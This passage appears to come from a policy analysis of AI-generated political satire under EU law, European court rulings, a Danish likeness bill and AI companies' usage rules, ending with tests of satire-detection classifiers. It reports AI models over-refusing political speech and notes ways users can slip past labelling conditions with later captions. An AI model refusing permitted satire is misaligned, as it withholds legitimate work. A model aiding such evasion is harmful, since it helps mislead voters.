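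The code's exclusion for satire does not cover a post that someone falsely calls satire, although it can be hard to prove that the claim is false. The rules conflict more deeply over sincere parody that many people believe. Such parody is not disinformation under the code, but under Article 34 it may still have a foreseeable effect on an election, whatever its maker intended.

A platform can ease this conflict by labelling the post instead of removing it. Article 35 lists prominent labels on realistic fakes among the measures a platform may take, and it covers fakes made with any tool, not only AI. A label on Musk's repost could have restored the information his caption left out. The platform would still have to notice the post in time and interpret it correctly. According to Enarsson, software alone made 52 per cent of the large platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025,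 and such software has trouble recognising irony.

### Political satire in the Strasbourg court

Enarsson looks for a better test in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The court first defined satire in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), a case about a painting that showed 34 public figures in sexual positions. One of them, a politician, had persuaded the Austrian courts to ban the painting's exhibition. The European court found, by four votes to three, that the ban violated Article 10. It described satire as social commentary that exaggerates and distorts reality "to provoke and agitate", and said that any interference with it needs particularly careful examination. The painting was obviously not meant to show real events, and the court read it as a comment on the politician's public role, not his private life.

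Politicians have to tolerate more mockery than private people. In *Alves da Silva v. Portugal* (2009), the Strasbourg court protected a man who had portrayed a politician as corrupt in a puppet show during a festival. It held that the politician had to tolerate the criticism even if he took the show literally. Satire on a matter of public interest also gets more protection than art that doesn't address one. *Nikowitz v. Austria* concerned an ironic magazine article about an injured sports star that included an invented remark by another athlete. The Austrian courts had treated the article as defamation because an inattentive reader might miss the irony. The Strasbourg court disagreed, partly because the article commented on society's attitude to its sporting heroes, and partly because it trusted the average reader to recognize the irony.

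That trust is hard to extend to AI video. The article's headings and photo caption made its tone clear, and its readers had bought a magazine, whereas a person scrolling through a feed may hear ten seconds of a cloned voice with no heading. The court has also repeatedly stressed that the satire before it was clear, so these judgments are much less helpful to a satirist whose work many people believed.

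The court also considers intent and good faith. In two cases that did not involve satire, *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007) and *Kita v. Poland* (2008), it sided with people who had made untrue claims about local politics, because they had meant to raise a matter of public concern and the Polish courts had ignored their motives. It applied similar reasoning in *Yevstifeyev v. Russia* (2024) to a video about gay adoptive parents. According to Enarsson, the judges found that the video was meant to mock an anti-gay campaign film and that it contributed to a debate about constitutional amendments.

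Hatred and the glorification of violence weaken the defence of humour. In *Z.B. v. France* (2021), the court upheld the conviction of a man who had sent his three-year-old nephew to nursery school in a T-shirt with terrorist slogans and said it was a joke. *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015) is closer to a false claim of satire. The comedian Dieudonné had brought a Holocaust denier on stage at a show to receive a mock prize. Despite the comic setting, the court treated the scene as a demonstration of antisemitism and refused to hear his complaint.

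An upcoming election can weigh in favour of protecting speech or of restricting it. The court tolerates livelier language during a campaign, when voters most need open debate. But in *Sanchez v. France* (2023), it said that hateful comments can do more harm in a political setting, and it accepted the fine that French courts had imposed on a politician for leaving other people's Islamophobic comments on his Facebook page.

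Moderators can see some of these factors, such as the target, the subject and the date of the election. They can rarely establish what the maker intended, and a post may have passed through many accounts before it reaches them. Enarsson therefore suggests that a post's spread, and the chance that it belongs to a coordinated campaign, may matter more to a platform than its maker's intent. This would be practical, but it would judge a parody partly by its popularity, even though successful parodies are supposed to spread.

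### False statements before an election

*Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019) shows how far a state may go against falsehoods in a campaign. A candidate had published a booklet criticising local politics. Polish election law let a court decide within 24 hours whether campaign material was false. The Polish court immediately found some of his statements untrue, ordered him to publish corrections in two newspapers and fined him. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that false claims about candidates need a quick response, but found this response disproportionate because exaggeration and provocation are normal in local politics.

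In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), a journalist wrote that a mayor chose a village to host a festival to win votes there. He offered no evidence, saying only that the claim came from public sources. Journalists usually enjoy strong protection, but the Strasbourg court found no violation in the penalty against him because he had not checked his facts and so had not acted in good faith. The judges also recognised a need to protect elections from false information that affects the result.

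The two judgments leave room for fast action against election falsehoods, provided that the national court examines the statement properly and allows for campaign exaggeration. Mendez was much less receptive when California argued that it needed to act fast. But Brzeziński and Staniszewski both meant their claims seriously, so neither case decides how the European Court of Human Rights would treat a joke. A satirist cannot be expected to show a factual basis for an invented scene. The nearest equivalent to good faith would be evidence that they expected the audience to recognise the invention, such as a caption, an absurd detail or a history of similar work.

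### Parody and pastiche in copyright

EU copyright law lets member states permit unlicensed copying "for the purpose of caricature, parody or pastiche". The Court of Justice defined parody in *Deckmyn v. Vandersteen* (2014). Johan Deckmyn, a politician from the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, had handed out calendars whose cover imitated a well-known Belgian comic book. In the original, a benefactor throws coins to a crowd. The calendar showed the mayor of Ghent throwing coins to veiled women and people of colour.

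The Court of Justice set two conditions for a parody. It must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and it must express humour or mockery. It need not make fun of the work it borrows from. This is the main difference from the American test in *Campbell*, which favours a parody aimed at the original. An artist who uses a studio's cartoon mouse to ridicule a senator therefore starts with a stronger case in Europe. But the national court must still strike a fair balance between the interests of the parodist and the copyright owner. The Court of Justice added that owners have a legitimate interest in not having their work associated with a discriminatory message, so a parody can meet both conditions and still lose on that ground.

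The second *Pelham* case dealt with pastiche. The producers of the 1997 song "Nur mir" had looped about two seconds of rhythm from a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. On 14 April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that pastiche covers a work that evokes an earlier one, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its protected elements to enter into a recognisable artistic or creative "dialogue" with it. The dialogue may be a tribute, an open imitation of style, or humorous or critical engagement. García Vidal (2026), in *Use as pastiche of another person’s work or rendition protected by copyright*, stresses that a pastiche does not have to be funny. The German courts still have to apply the test to "Nur mir".

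The EU's exception for pastiche does not require proof of what the artist intended. It is enough that a person who knows the earlier work would recognise the pastiche, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026). The exception does not cover concealed imitation or plagiarism, or excuse every creative use of someone else's material.

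Under copyright law, whether a video is a pastiche thus depends on how an informed viewer would see it, while under the AI Act, deployers should consider the viewers who are easiest to fool. The same video can be both a recognisable pastiche and a deepfake without conflict, because copyright law allows the maker to copy and the AI Act only requires a disclosure.

### Denmark's likeness bill

A Danish bill would go further than disclosure and require consent. Culture minister Zenia Stampe introduced it on 8 October 2026, and it would ban people from sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without that person's permission. An earlier draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but no law was in place by then. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Stampe now hopes the law will take effect at the new year.

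The earlier draft explicitly exempted imitations that were mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of society or of people in power, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The exemption did not apply to misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar limit in the October bill.

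The limit covers work that is mainly satire but still does serious harm as misinformation, a case the disinformation code leaves open. Its weakness is the word "misinformation". Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, a question to the minister from the Danish parliament's culture committee, relays a warning from the think tank Justitia that Danish law does not clearly define the term. A satirist might not know whether a joke counted as misinformation until a court ruled.

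Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and says the courts will have to decide when people are using satire as an excuse. Someone turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told reporters that she found it a violation to see her face and body manipulated, even if such a video carries the word "satire" at the end or appears on a satire page.

In practice, platforms would often be the first to decide whether an unauthorised imitation was mainly satire. Under the earlier draft, people could use the Digital Services Act's procedures to report such an imitation as illegal content (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The platform would then have to judge quickly, and removing the imitation would usually be the safer choice.

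France already makes it a crime to share an AI-generated likeness of someone without their consent, unless it is obviously artificial or expressly labelled as such. A French satirist can therefore comply by making the picture absurd or labelling it, whereas the Danish exemption would depend on the content and its possible harm.

### The four test cases in Europe

The cartoon of a head of state as a baby gets the same result as in the United States. It doesn't look authentic, so under the AI Act it is not a deepfake and needs no label. The Strasbourg cases protect it as obvious exaggeration about a politician, and the Danish bill would not apply because the imitation is not realistic.

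The photorealistic picture of the arrest needs a standard label if a professional makes it, because nothing in it is evidently satirical and it resembles the Commission's example of celebrities doing things that never happened. It could qualify for the lighter disclosure if a well-known satirical magazine published it with a caption connecting the arrest to one of the politician's policies. Unlike the American election laws, the AI Act also covers foreign heads of state and applies all year. But a private person who makes the picture as a joke has no duty under Article 50(4), whereas Minnesota's law can apply to anyone.

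Minnesota and EU law differ most on the video with the cloned voice. In Minnesota, the word "parody" in the title put Kohls's video outside the statute. In the EU, the title could at most help him qualify for the lighter duty. He would still have to disclose the use of AI, because viewers could not tell from the title whether the voice came from AI or a human impressionist. Article 50(4) probably would not cover a repost like Franson's, which would leave the platform to deal with it under the Digital Services Act. Kohls's reuse of Harris's advert would have a good chance of qualifying as parody under *Deckmyn*, because the video evokes the original, differs from it noticeably and mocks her.

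The satire clause may not cover the joke notice with a false polling date. Article 50(4) has a separate rule for AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, including democratic processes, and this rule has no lighter requirement for satire. A publisher can avoid labelling the text through human review and editorial responsibility, but the guidelines treat fact-checking as a minimum part of that review, and an invented date would be unlikely to pass. If the notice is a realistic picture of an official document, it may instead count as a deepfake of an object. If a person wrote the text without AI, Article 50 does not apply.

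The risk to the vote matters more here than how content is labelled. A large platform has to consider foreseeable harm to an election even if the author was joking. *Staniszewski* suggests that a state may penalise false election information when its author did not act in good faith. American states can also act against false voting dates, but in the EU the platform itself has a legal duty to reduce the risk, even if no prosecutor has proved what the author knew.

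## How AI companies write the rule

AI companies' own rules restrict content on one or more of five grounds: whom it shows, whether that person has agreed, how realistic it looks, what the user wants it for, and whether it could mislead people. For a satirist, the ground often matters more than whether the rule mentions satire. For example, a cartoon of a president as a baby breaks a ban on depicting presidents but not a ban on misleading people.

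### Anthropic's exemption for disclosed satire

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, forbids users in its *Usage Policy* to impersonate real people or organisations in order to attribute content to them falsely or mislead audiences about its origin. The same item exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.

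Anthropic does not say whether a title, an account name or a line in the caption counts as clear disclosure, whereas California's law specified the wording and size of the text. Kohls's "PARODY" title would probably qualify, but Novak's fake police page would not, because he deleted the comments that revealed it was a joke. An unlabelled deadpan parody therefore falls outside Anthropic's exemption, even though a federal appeals court wrote in Novak's case that parodists need not label their work. A user can also easily evade the condition by promising a label and then posting without one.

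Anthropic's satire exemption applies only to its impersonation rule. Its separate election rules do not mention satire. One bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, including "synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic", so a parody labelled as AI-made should pass. Another bans false or misleading information about candidates, parties and voting procedures. This rule is harder to apply because satire about a candidate is usually false if read literally. A sensible reviewer would hold that a joke nobody believes is not false information, but a stricter one could argue that Anthropic deliberately left satire out of the election rules, since it exempted satire from the impersonation rule.

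Anthropic also forbids using its products to "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass" individuals. Much political satire is meant to humiliate someone. The European Court of Human Rights expects politicians to tolerate more mockery than private people, but the rule doesn't distinguish between them, so a reviewer would have to.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) broadly banned political campaign content. The company's *Usage policy update* (2025), in force from 15 September 2025, relaxed that ban. The current text focuses on deception, such as fake personas and hidden sponsors, so a campaign's openly partisan joke is easier to defend now than it was in 2024.

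Anthropic's Safeguards Team enforces the policy, and automatic checks can block an output while the model is generating it. Anthropic tells users that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and so admits that over-refusal happens. But this doesn't help a satirist find out whether the policy prohibits the work or the software blocked it by mistake.

### OpenAI's likeness clause

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, do not mention satire. Their likeness clause covers any use of a person's image or voice that lacks consent and "could confuse authenticity". Content therefore falls outside the clause if the person consented or if the style is obviously unreal. OpenAI merged its separate product rules into one set on 29 October 2025, and its policies included the likeness clause by that November.

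The word "could" makes OpenAI's rule strict, because a user can break it without intending to deceive anyone and without anyone being deceived. Anthropic's impersonation ban applies to people who set out to mislead, so a satirist who overestimates the audience's ability to recognize satire may break OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's. OpenAI doesn't specify whose confusion counts. Minnesota's standard is a reasonable person, while the European guidelines include children and people who know little about AI, so a realistic but absurd picture could pass Minnesota's test and fail the European one.

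The clause also leaves unclear whether a caption identifying a realistic image as satire makes it acceptable. If it does, OpenAI would have to rely on a caption that nobody has written yet when it checks the request. If it doesn't, OpenAI prohibits realistic satire of anyone who hasn't agreed to it, including nearly all realistic political satire. A user can exploit the same gap to deceive people by requesting a harmless-looking picture and adding a false caption later. The clause covers how people use a likeness, so OpenAI can still close the account if it finds out.

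OpenAI lets users appeal, and it may grant chosen partners exceptions for uses that benefit society. The example it gives is national security work. Anthropic has similar schemes for researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A scheme for satirists would let an AI company verify who they are, but it would help established magazines more than a lone YouTuber like Kohls.

### From a ban on real people to an opt-out list

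OpenAI's earlier rule was based on who an image depicted. In its plans for the 2024 elections, the company wrote that DALL·E, then its image generator, had guardrails to decline requests for images of real people, "including candidates". Such a ban requires no judgement about humour or intent, so it blocks the baby cartoon as well as the fake arrest. Its weakness is that it relies on a list of names, and a picture can suggest a famous person even if the request doesn't name one.

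In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into ChatGPT and reversed this policy. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, explained why in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that public figures were difficult to handle when news, satire and the interests of the person depicted overlapped. OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict. Jang also wrote that staff had caught themselves asking whether people really needed better memes when they could hurt someone. She came to think the question was unfair, because people should not have to justify everyday humour against hypothetical worst cases.

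The opt-out avoids one awkward judgement, but it lets the target of a joke decide whether ChatGPT can make it. Falwell could not stop Hustler's parody with a lawsuit, whereas a head of state who dislikes being drawn as a baby could stop ChatGPT from doing so by submitting a form. The form asks OpenAI not to generate any depiction of the person, so a politician with good reason to fear fake images of their arrest cannot block those without also blocking caricatures.

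The opt-out list protects only people who know about it. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, described a flood of images of public figures within weeks of the launch. It suggested that Australian politicians had either chosen not to opt out or did not know they could.

By July 2025, OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) let users generate many public figures from a text description, subject to the opt-out, but required explicit consent before anyone edited an existing image of a real person. The consent requirement restricted photomontage, an old form of political satire. A user could generate a president in a clown costume from a description, but could not upload a press photograph and add the costume without consent.

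The distinction makes more sense for private people. An image generator's training data includes few or no pictures of them, so anyone who wants to fake their likeness normally has to upload one. For presidents, the distinction restricts the satirist's method but does little to prevent deception, because the generator can already produce their faces. The November 2026 usage policies include the general likeness clause but not the editing rule or the opt-out list.

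### Consent and the Sora disputes

OpenAI chose a stricter rule for video. Its Sora 2 app, launched in September 2025, let living people lend their likeness and choose who could use it. OpenAI initially allowed videos of historical figures too, although the dead could not consent. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his estate considered disrespectful, and in October the company paused videos of King at the estate's request. It acknowledged a strong free speech interest in depicting historical figures, but concluded that public figures and their families should have the final say.

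Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes* quoted a commentator on the pause who asked whether videos of dead icons were "tribute, satire, or desecration". OpenAI tightened its safeguards the same month under pressure from the actor Bryan Cranston and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. According to Tom's Guide, Google had avoided a similar dispute because it designed its Veo 3 video generator to avoid the likenesses of celebrities and historical figures. That design amounts to a built-in identity ban, which lets Google avoid arguing over each video but blocks good satire along with bad.

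The King estate had a fair complaint. A clip that only makes a dead man look foolish doesn't criticise anyone's conduct, so the case for calling it satire is weak. But a family veto also covers videos with a stronger claim to be satire. Americans still quote King in political arguments, and a satirist might want to show him listening to a politician who quotes him selectively. The estate could refuse that video because it disliked the politics or wanted to control his image.

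OpenAI later let Sora users upload pictures of other people if they attested that those people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026). This requirement can stop honest satirists, because few politicians will agree to be mocked, while letting through anyone willing to lie. However, a false attestation does give the company a clear reason to close an account. The trade-off is better for private people, since there is less public interest in mocking them and a user can ask a friend for consent.

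OpenAI no longer offers Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company announced the closure in March 2026 while trying to save computing power and narrow its focus. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the last day for the app and website, and 24 September as the last day for developers' access. Consent is still one of the two conditions in the company's likeness clause.

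### Cartoons instead of refusals

Two weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI added a rule limiting how realistic some election images can be, described in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). When a user requests an image that shows election interference or may discourage voting, ChatGPT produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a photorealistic image, so that viewers are less likely to mistake an invented scene for documentary evidence. The company wrote that this "preserves room for illustrations and social commentary".

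This approach suits satire better than refusal. A cartoonist who wants to show officials stuffing a ballot box still gets the image, and nobody has to decide whether the request was sincere. The rule also doesn't depend on a caption that may disappear when someone reposts the file.

A rule that favors cartoons over realistic images disadvantages satire that needs to look real. A mock news photograph works by contrasting a sober style with a ridiculous event, and Stanusch and colleagues found that most of the AI satire in their sample was photorealistic. Favoring cartoons also does little to prevent written lies, since the caption under a cartoon can still give a false polling date. OpenAI accounts for this by applying its bans on election interference and on discouraging voters to cartoons too.

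The change is narrow. For example, a fake arrest of a politician does not depict election interference and may not discourage anyone from voting, so it would normally fall under the general likeness clause.

### Rules about purpose

OpenAI's campaign rule depends on what the user is doing with the content. Its ban on "scaled campaign messaging" extends to parties, ballot measures and implied advocacy. The ban applies to every user, not only to campaigns, and human review does not exempt individually targeted messages. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

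A satirical account that uses ChatGPT to produce jokes against one candidate every day is hard to classify under OpenAI's rules. OpenAI sets no numerical limit, and its examples of banned campaign content include posts and comments. It advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale. On that reading, a satirist who writes each joke separately is safer than one who automates the account, even if the jokes are identical.

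Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has a broader rule. According to ConductAtlas, it bans images made for a political campaign or to try to sway an election, at any scale and whether or not they deceive anyone. A cartoonist who draws a candidate as a baby shortly before an election presumably hopes to change some readers' votes. The rule bans the cartoon for that reason, but not the same drawing by someone with no view on the result. This is a poor way to separate satire from deception, because political cartoons normally aim to persuade openly. It also penalises users for being candid about their purpose.

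OpenAI makes a different distinction in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version prohibited content designed to manipulate the political views of particular individuals or demographic groups, but allowed political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerned (OpenAI, 2025). The rule therefore allows most published satire, such as a mock speech written for a general audience. It would prohibit a parody advert tailored to frighten young voters, even if every viewer understood that it was a parody.

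Under the 2025 text, the model should also assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, and should never ask about intent "for the purpose of determining whether to refuse or comply". Asking would be nearly useless for satire, since anyone can say they are joking, but the rule also means that an honest satirist has to volunteer the context. OpenAI left many abuses that occur after generation to its usage policies and system-level enforcement.

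The 2025 text did not forbid mockery as such. It told the model to avoid gratuitous abuse of individuals unless the user explicitly asked for it, and gave the example of a balding professor who requests a roast of himself. It prohibited hateful content about protected groups even if the user asked for it. The privacy section's rule on public figures covered personal information, such as a mayor's private phone number, and did not apply to caricature.

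According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, and changed some default behaviour. Readers applying the Model Spec to a new request may therefore want to check the current wording, especially on intent, before relying on the 2025 text.

Models do not always follow such documents. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's specification 79 per cent of the time on average, but followed the part on avoiding political manipulation less often. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked models for critical flyers and poems. The models refused 14 per cent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 per cent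 of those about countries with restrictive laws. Models may therefore refuse satire more often when its target is a ruler who punishes mockery at home.

The companies' rules also make it harder for outside auditors to measure this. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic bans attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. An auditor who sends ordinary satirical requests is probably safe under Anthropic's wording, but OpenAI's is broad enough that it would be prudent to get permission first.

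### The argument over identity bans

An identity ban is crude, but a company can enforce it without knowing who will eventually see the output. A promise by Kohls to add a title could not have stopped Musk from reposting the Harris video without a label. If the software had refused to clone Harris's voice, there would have been no file to repost. The ban is also easier to document and test than a judgement about intent, which matters to anyone who, like Leibowicz and Cardona, wants companies to explain their decisions in grey areas.

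Dignity is another argument for identity bans. Stampe, the Danish minister, objects to fakes of herself even when they are labelled satire, and an identity ban respects that objection. A private company that refuses to generate images of a president is also not censoring anyone in the legal sense, because cartoonists can still draw the president themselves.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because AI tools matter most to people who cannot draw, and a political joke loses much of its force if it cannot show the politician. Suppose someone wants a flamboyant painted portrait, in drag, of a senator who has voted to restrict drag shows. The costume criticises that vote only if viewers recognise the senator, so an invented face would not work. No reader would mistake the painting for a news photograph, but an identity ban blocks it anyway.

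The ban also tends to protect the wrong people. A generator can usually draw someone from a name alone only if that person appears often in its training data, so a list of forbidden names mostly protects the famous. American and European courts, by contrast, give politicians less protection from mockery than private citizens. Private citizens mainly need protection from images made with uploaded photographs, which a list of names does not address.

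Most of the refusals would also prevent little deception, since most of the political deepfakes in Wack and colleagues' sample were unrealistic. The ban may make casual satirists give up without stopping determined deceivers, who can switch to software that doesn't have it. Companies don't publish figures on how many people give up or switch, so the size of this effect is unknown.

On balance, an identity ban is justified for realistic images and cloned voices of living people, but not for cartoons. The case is strongest in the last days of a campaign, when a correction may arrive too late. A company that can restyle an image, as OpenAI does for election interference, can remove most of the risk without removing the person. Realistic satire would still lose some of its force. Kohls's video is a fair example, since much of its effect came from the accuracy of the voice.

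### The four test cases under the companies' rules

The table applies the rules as written, whether or not a company's products can make the content. The Midjourney column covers the company's rules on elections and misinformation. "No answer" means the wording leaves the point open.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Cartoon of a head of state as a baby | Outside the likeness clause, because nobody would take it for real | Not impersonation. No answer on whether mocking a politician counts as humiliating an individual | Banned if meant to influence an election |
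| (b) Photorealistic arrest | Banned without consent if it could confuse people. No answer on whether a satirical caption would cure it | Banned if misleading. No answer on whether a satirical caption would cure it | Banned if meant to spread misinformation. No answer on satire |
| (c) Cloned voice in a video titled "parody" | Voice is covered. No answer on whether the title prevents confusion. Banned if part of scaled campaign messaging | The title probably satisfies the impersonation exemption. No answer on whether it also discloses that the voice is synthetic | The election rule refers to images. No answer on voices |
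| (d) Joke notice with a false polling date | Banned if it works to keep people from voting. No answer on an obvious joke | Banned as false information about voting. No answer on an obvious joke | Banned if meant to influence the election or spread misinformation. No answer on satire |

The fake arrest shows a limit of Anthropic's exemption. A picture of a politician in handcuffs doesn't impersonate the politician, because it isn't presented as coming from them. The nearest rule is the ban on misleading information about people and events, which has no satire clause. A satirist couldn't simply cite the exemption and would have to argue that a caption stops the picture from misleading anyone.

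The cloned voice raises the same difficulty as it does under the EU's rules, because the word "parody" discloses that the clip is a joke but not that the voice is AI-made. Anthropic seems to want both facts disclosed when the voice belongs to a candidate. A title such as "AI parody" would disclose both while barely weakening the joke. Under OpenAI's clause, even that title may not be enough, because the voice could still confuse someone who hears the clip without the title.

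AI companies have good reason not to exempt satire from their bans on false polling notices, but if reviewers apply the bans literally, they will block more than they need to. For example, a notice inviting one party's supporters to vote on 31 February gives a false date, but no one can turn up that day because it doesn't exist.

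## How a model judges whether something is satire

When a user asks ChatGPT for a picture, software applies OpenAI's rules before any person could review the request. The software has to decide questions the written policies leave open, such as whether a picture of a fake arrest "could confuse authenticity". It often has only a few lines of text to go on, and perhaps an uploaded photograph.

### The checks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

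OpenAI checks the request, the input to the image generator and the finished picture, and any of these checks can stop the process. Satire is easiest to recognize in the request, which may name the target, describe an absurd scene or explain the joke.

The second check analyses the text and any uploaded pictures together to catch malicious edits, because the same instruction can be harmless for one picture and harmful for another. Adding handcuffs to a stock photograph of an actor deceives nobody, but adding them to a press photograph of a minister might deceive people.

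After generation, the safety reasoning model examines the picture. Only this check can account for how realistic the picture turned out, since a requested caricature can come out close to a photograph or a requested realistic scene too odd to fool anyone.

OpenAI does not explain how these checks treat political satire. Under its likeness clause, satire would matter indirectly, as a reason to think a picture will not confuse people. The safeguards are meant to block religious satire, so correctly recognising a request as religious satire could lead to a refusal.

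Several checks in a row catch more deception than one, but they also block more satire. If each of the three checks wrongly blocked 5 per cent of legitimate satire, and their errors were independent, together they would block about 14 per cent. The real errors probably overlap, since the same model carries out two of the checks, so the total would be lower. A company that measures each check separately can still underestimate how much satire the whole system blocks.

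The user chooses the caption and audience only after these checks, and both can greatly affect whether viewers take the content as satire. Stanusch and colleagues found an Instagram video of realistic AI-made interviews with supposed Iranian citizens after the fall of their government. The description presented the clips as satire, but it opened with "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians", and viewers had to expand it to find the hashtag "#ai". A generator could have produced the same interviews for an honest satirist or for someone who meant to pass them off as news. A check can therefore only estimate how people would interpret the content with the captions it is likely to get.

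### Cues to satirical intent

Implausibility is probably the most useful cue at this stage. The political satire that Stanusch and colleagues found was mostly photorealistic but absurd. Over 80 per cent of all the AI content in their search results, which also covered topics such as health and history, was photorealistic too. A check based on whether the scene could have happened would allow the satire, whereas one that used photorealism as a sign of deception would block most of it.

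This cue can fail in both directions. The Iranian interviews showed nothing impossible, and true stories can look like jokes. In *A Multi-Modal Method for Satire Detection using Textual and Visual Cues* (2020), Li, Levi and colleagues trained a classifier on headlines and pictures from satirical and mainstream news sites. It labelled as satire a true story about a cutout of Jeffrey Epstein in the stands at a British football match. It also labelled as real news a satirical story about Bernie Sanders joining the "alt-right", an error the researchers attributed to a lack of political knowledge. A model whose knowledge is out of date can also mistake real news for satire, because an arrest that seemed absurd when its training ended may since have happened.

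A model needs less knowledge of the news to recognize exaggeration in the picture itself, such as a giant head on a tiny body. Obvious exaggeration is a dependable sign that nobody will mistake the picture for a record of an event. Slight exaggeration may just look like an unflattering photograph.

Visual style also reveals little about what the user wants an image for, although a cartoon or an oil painting will not pass as a photograph. Traces of digital editing do not help. Li and colleagues used them to recognise satire and classified 44 per cent of articles correctly, when labelling every article as regular news would have scored 60 per cent. Such traces would be meaningless in an image generator anyway, because every picture it produces is synthetic.

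Understanding political satire requires knowing its target, but the target does little to distinguish satire from deception because satirists and deceivers pick the same politicians. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) illustrates the difficulty. The study used a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together, to sort posts by apparent intent. Its "Defamatory" category covers mocking or attacking people, while "Benign" includes satirical political content, so a picture that mocks a prime minister could belong in either.

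A user's claim that a request is satire is evidence only to the extent that honest users make it more often than dishonest ones, and that difference would soon disappear if a published rule rewarded the word "satire". *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reserves the word "deepfake" for derogatory portrayals whose makers hide the use of AI. That distinction suggests a better criterion, but a model cannot apply it when generating a picture, because the user can decide to hide the use of AI afterward.

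Text in the image is normally the only context that stays with the file when it is shared. The output check can read a ridiculous headline on a mock front page, or the word "parody" across a poster, without relying on the user's honesty. Such text is a weaker cue if it is small or easy to crop out. Text can also be the deceptive part, as in a fake polling notice.

### The S-HArM test

S-HArM is a dataset for testing whether a classifier can infer why someone made an AI image. Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues built it for *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?* (2025) from 9,576 images posted on X and Reddit with their accompanying text, with 3,192 examples each of humour or satire, art, and misinformation. The researchers labelled Reddit images by forum or tag, so a post in a forum for AI memes counted as humour. On X, they identified satire and misinformation from Community Notes, in which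 users mark posts as satirical or misleading, and took the art from an art community.

Skoularikis and colleagues trained their classifiers on separate material, which they made by running real pictures from X and Reddit through the image generator Stable Diffusion and keeping the original text. This gave them about 87,500 examples for each of three methods of generation. The best classifier scored 96.6 per cent on examples of this kind that it had not trained on, but only 71.6 per cent on S-HArM. They also tested Llama 3.2, an open model from 2024, without giving it any examples.

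| Method | Accuracy on S-HArM |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| Trained classifier, image only | 62.9% |
| Trained classifier, text only | 65.4% |
| Trained classifier, image and text | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2, no examples | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.2, told to prefer "misinformation" over "satire" | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2, same instruction, after describing the image | 66.7% |

The text was more useful than the image, and the two together were better than either alone. But the text in S-HArM is what people wrote when they posted the image, so a generator would not have it before making the image. The user's request can replace some of that information, but the study did not test how much.

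The scores are also hard to interpret because the categories came from different platforms. All the misinformation came from X, while 2,756 of the 3,192 satirical posts came from Reddit. The art was split evenly between the two. A rule that labelled every X post misinformation and every Reddit post satire would therefore score 62.1 per cent, almost as high as the image-only classifier, without using any of the content.

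The classifiers did not receive the name of the platform, but they could have learned to recognise its style. Skoularikis and colleagues note that the X posts had longer text on average. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) treats text length as a known source of misleading results in tests of fake-news and sarcasm detection.

The results for satire fit this explanation. The best classifier recognised 69.6 per cent of the satire from Reddit but only 13.6 per cent of the satire from X, or about 59 of 436 posts. The platform cannot explain everything, however. The training data contained no art from X, so a classifier that relied on the platform alone would have labelled that art misinformation. This one recognised 72.7 per cent of the art from X in the test, more than it did of the art from Reddit.

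The satire from X was probably harder to judge as well. A post was included only if someone had written a Community Note about it, and one of the two marks that could qualify it was for misleading satire. Jokes that everyone understood would rarely attract a note. The 13.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate for satire in general, but it may be more accurate for realistic or deadpan satire, which most needs an exemption.

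Llama's accuracy rose from 50.1 to 62.3 per cent because of one added instruction to choose "misinformation" when unsure between that and "satire". The instruction gave Llama no new information about the images and only changed which error it made in doubtful cases. Skoularikis and colleagues report Llama's overall accuracy but not its accuracy on satire, which may have fallen.

### Newer models and other languages

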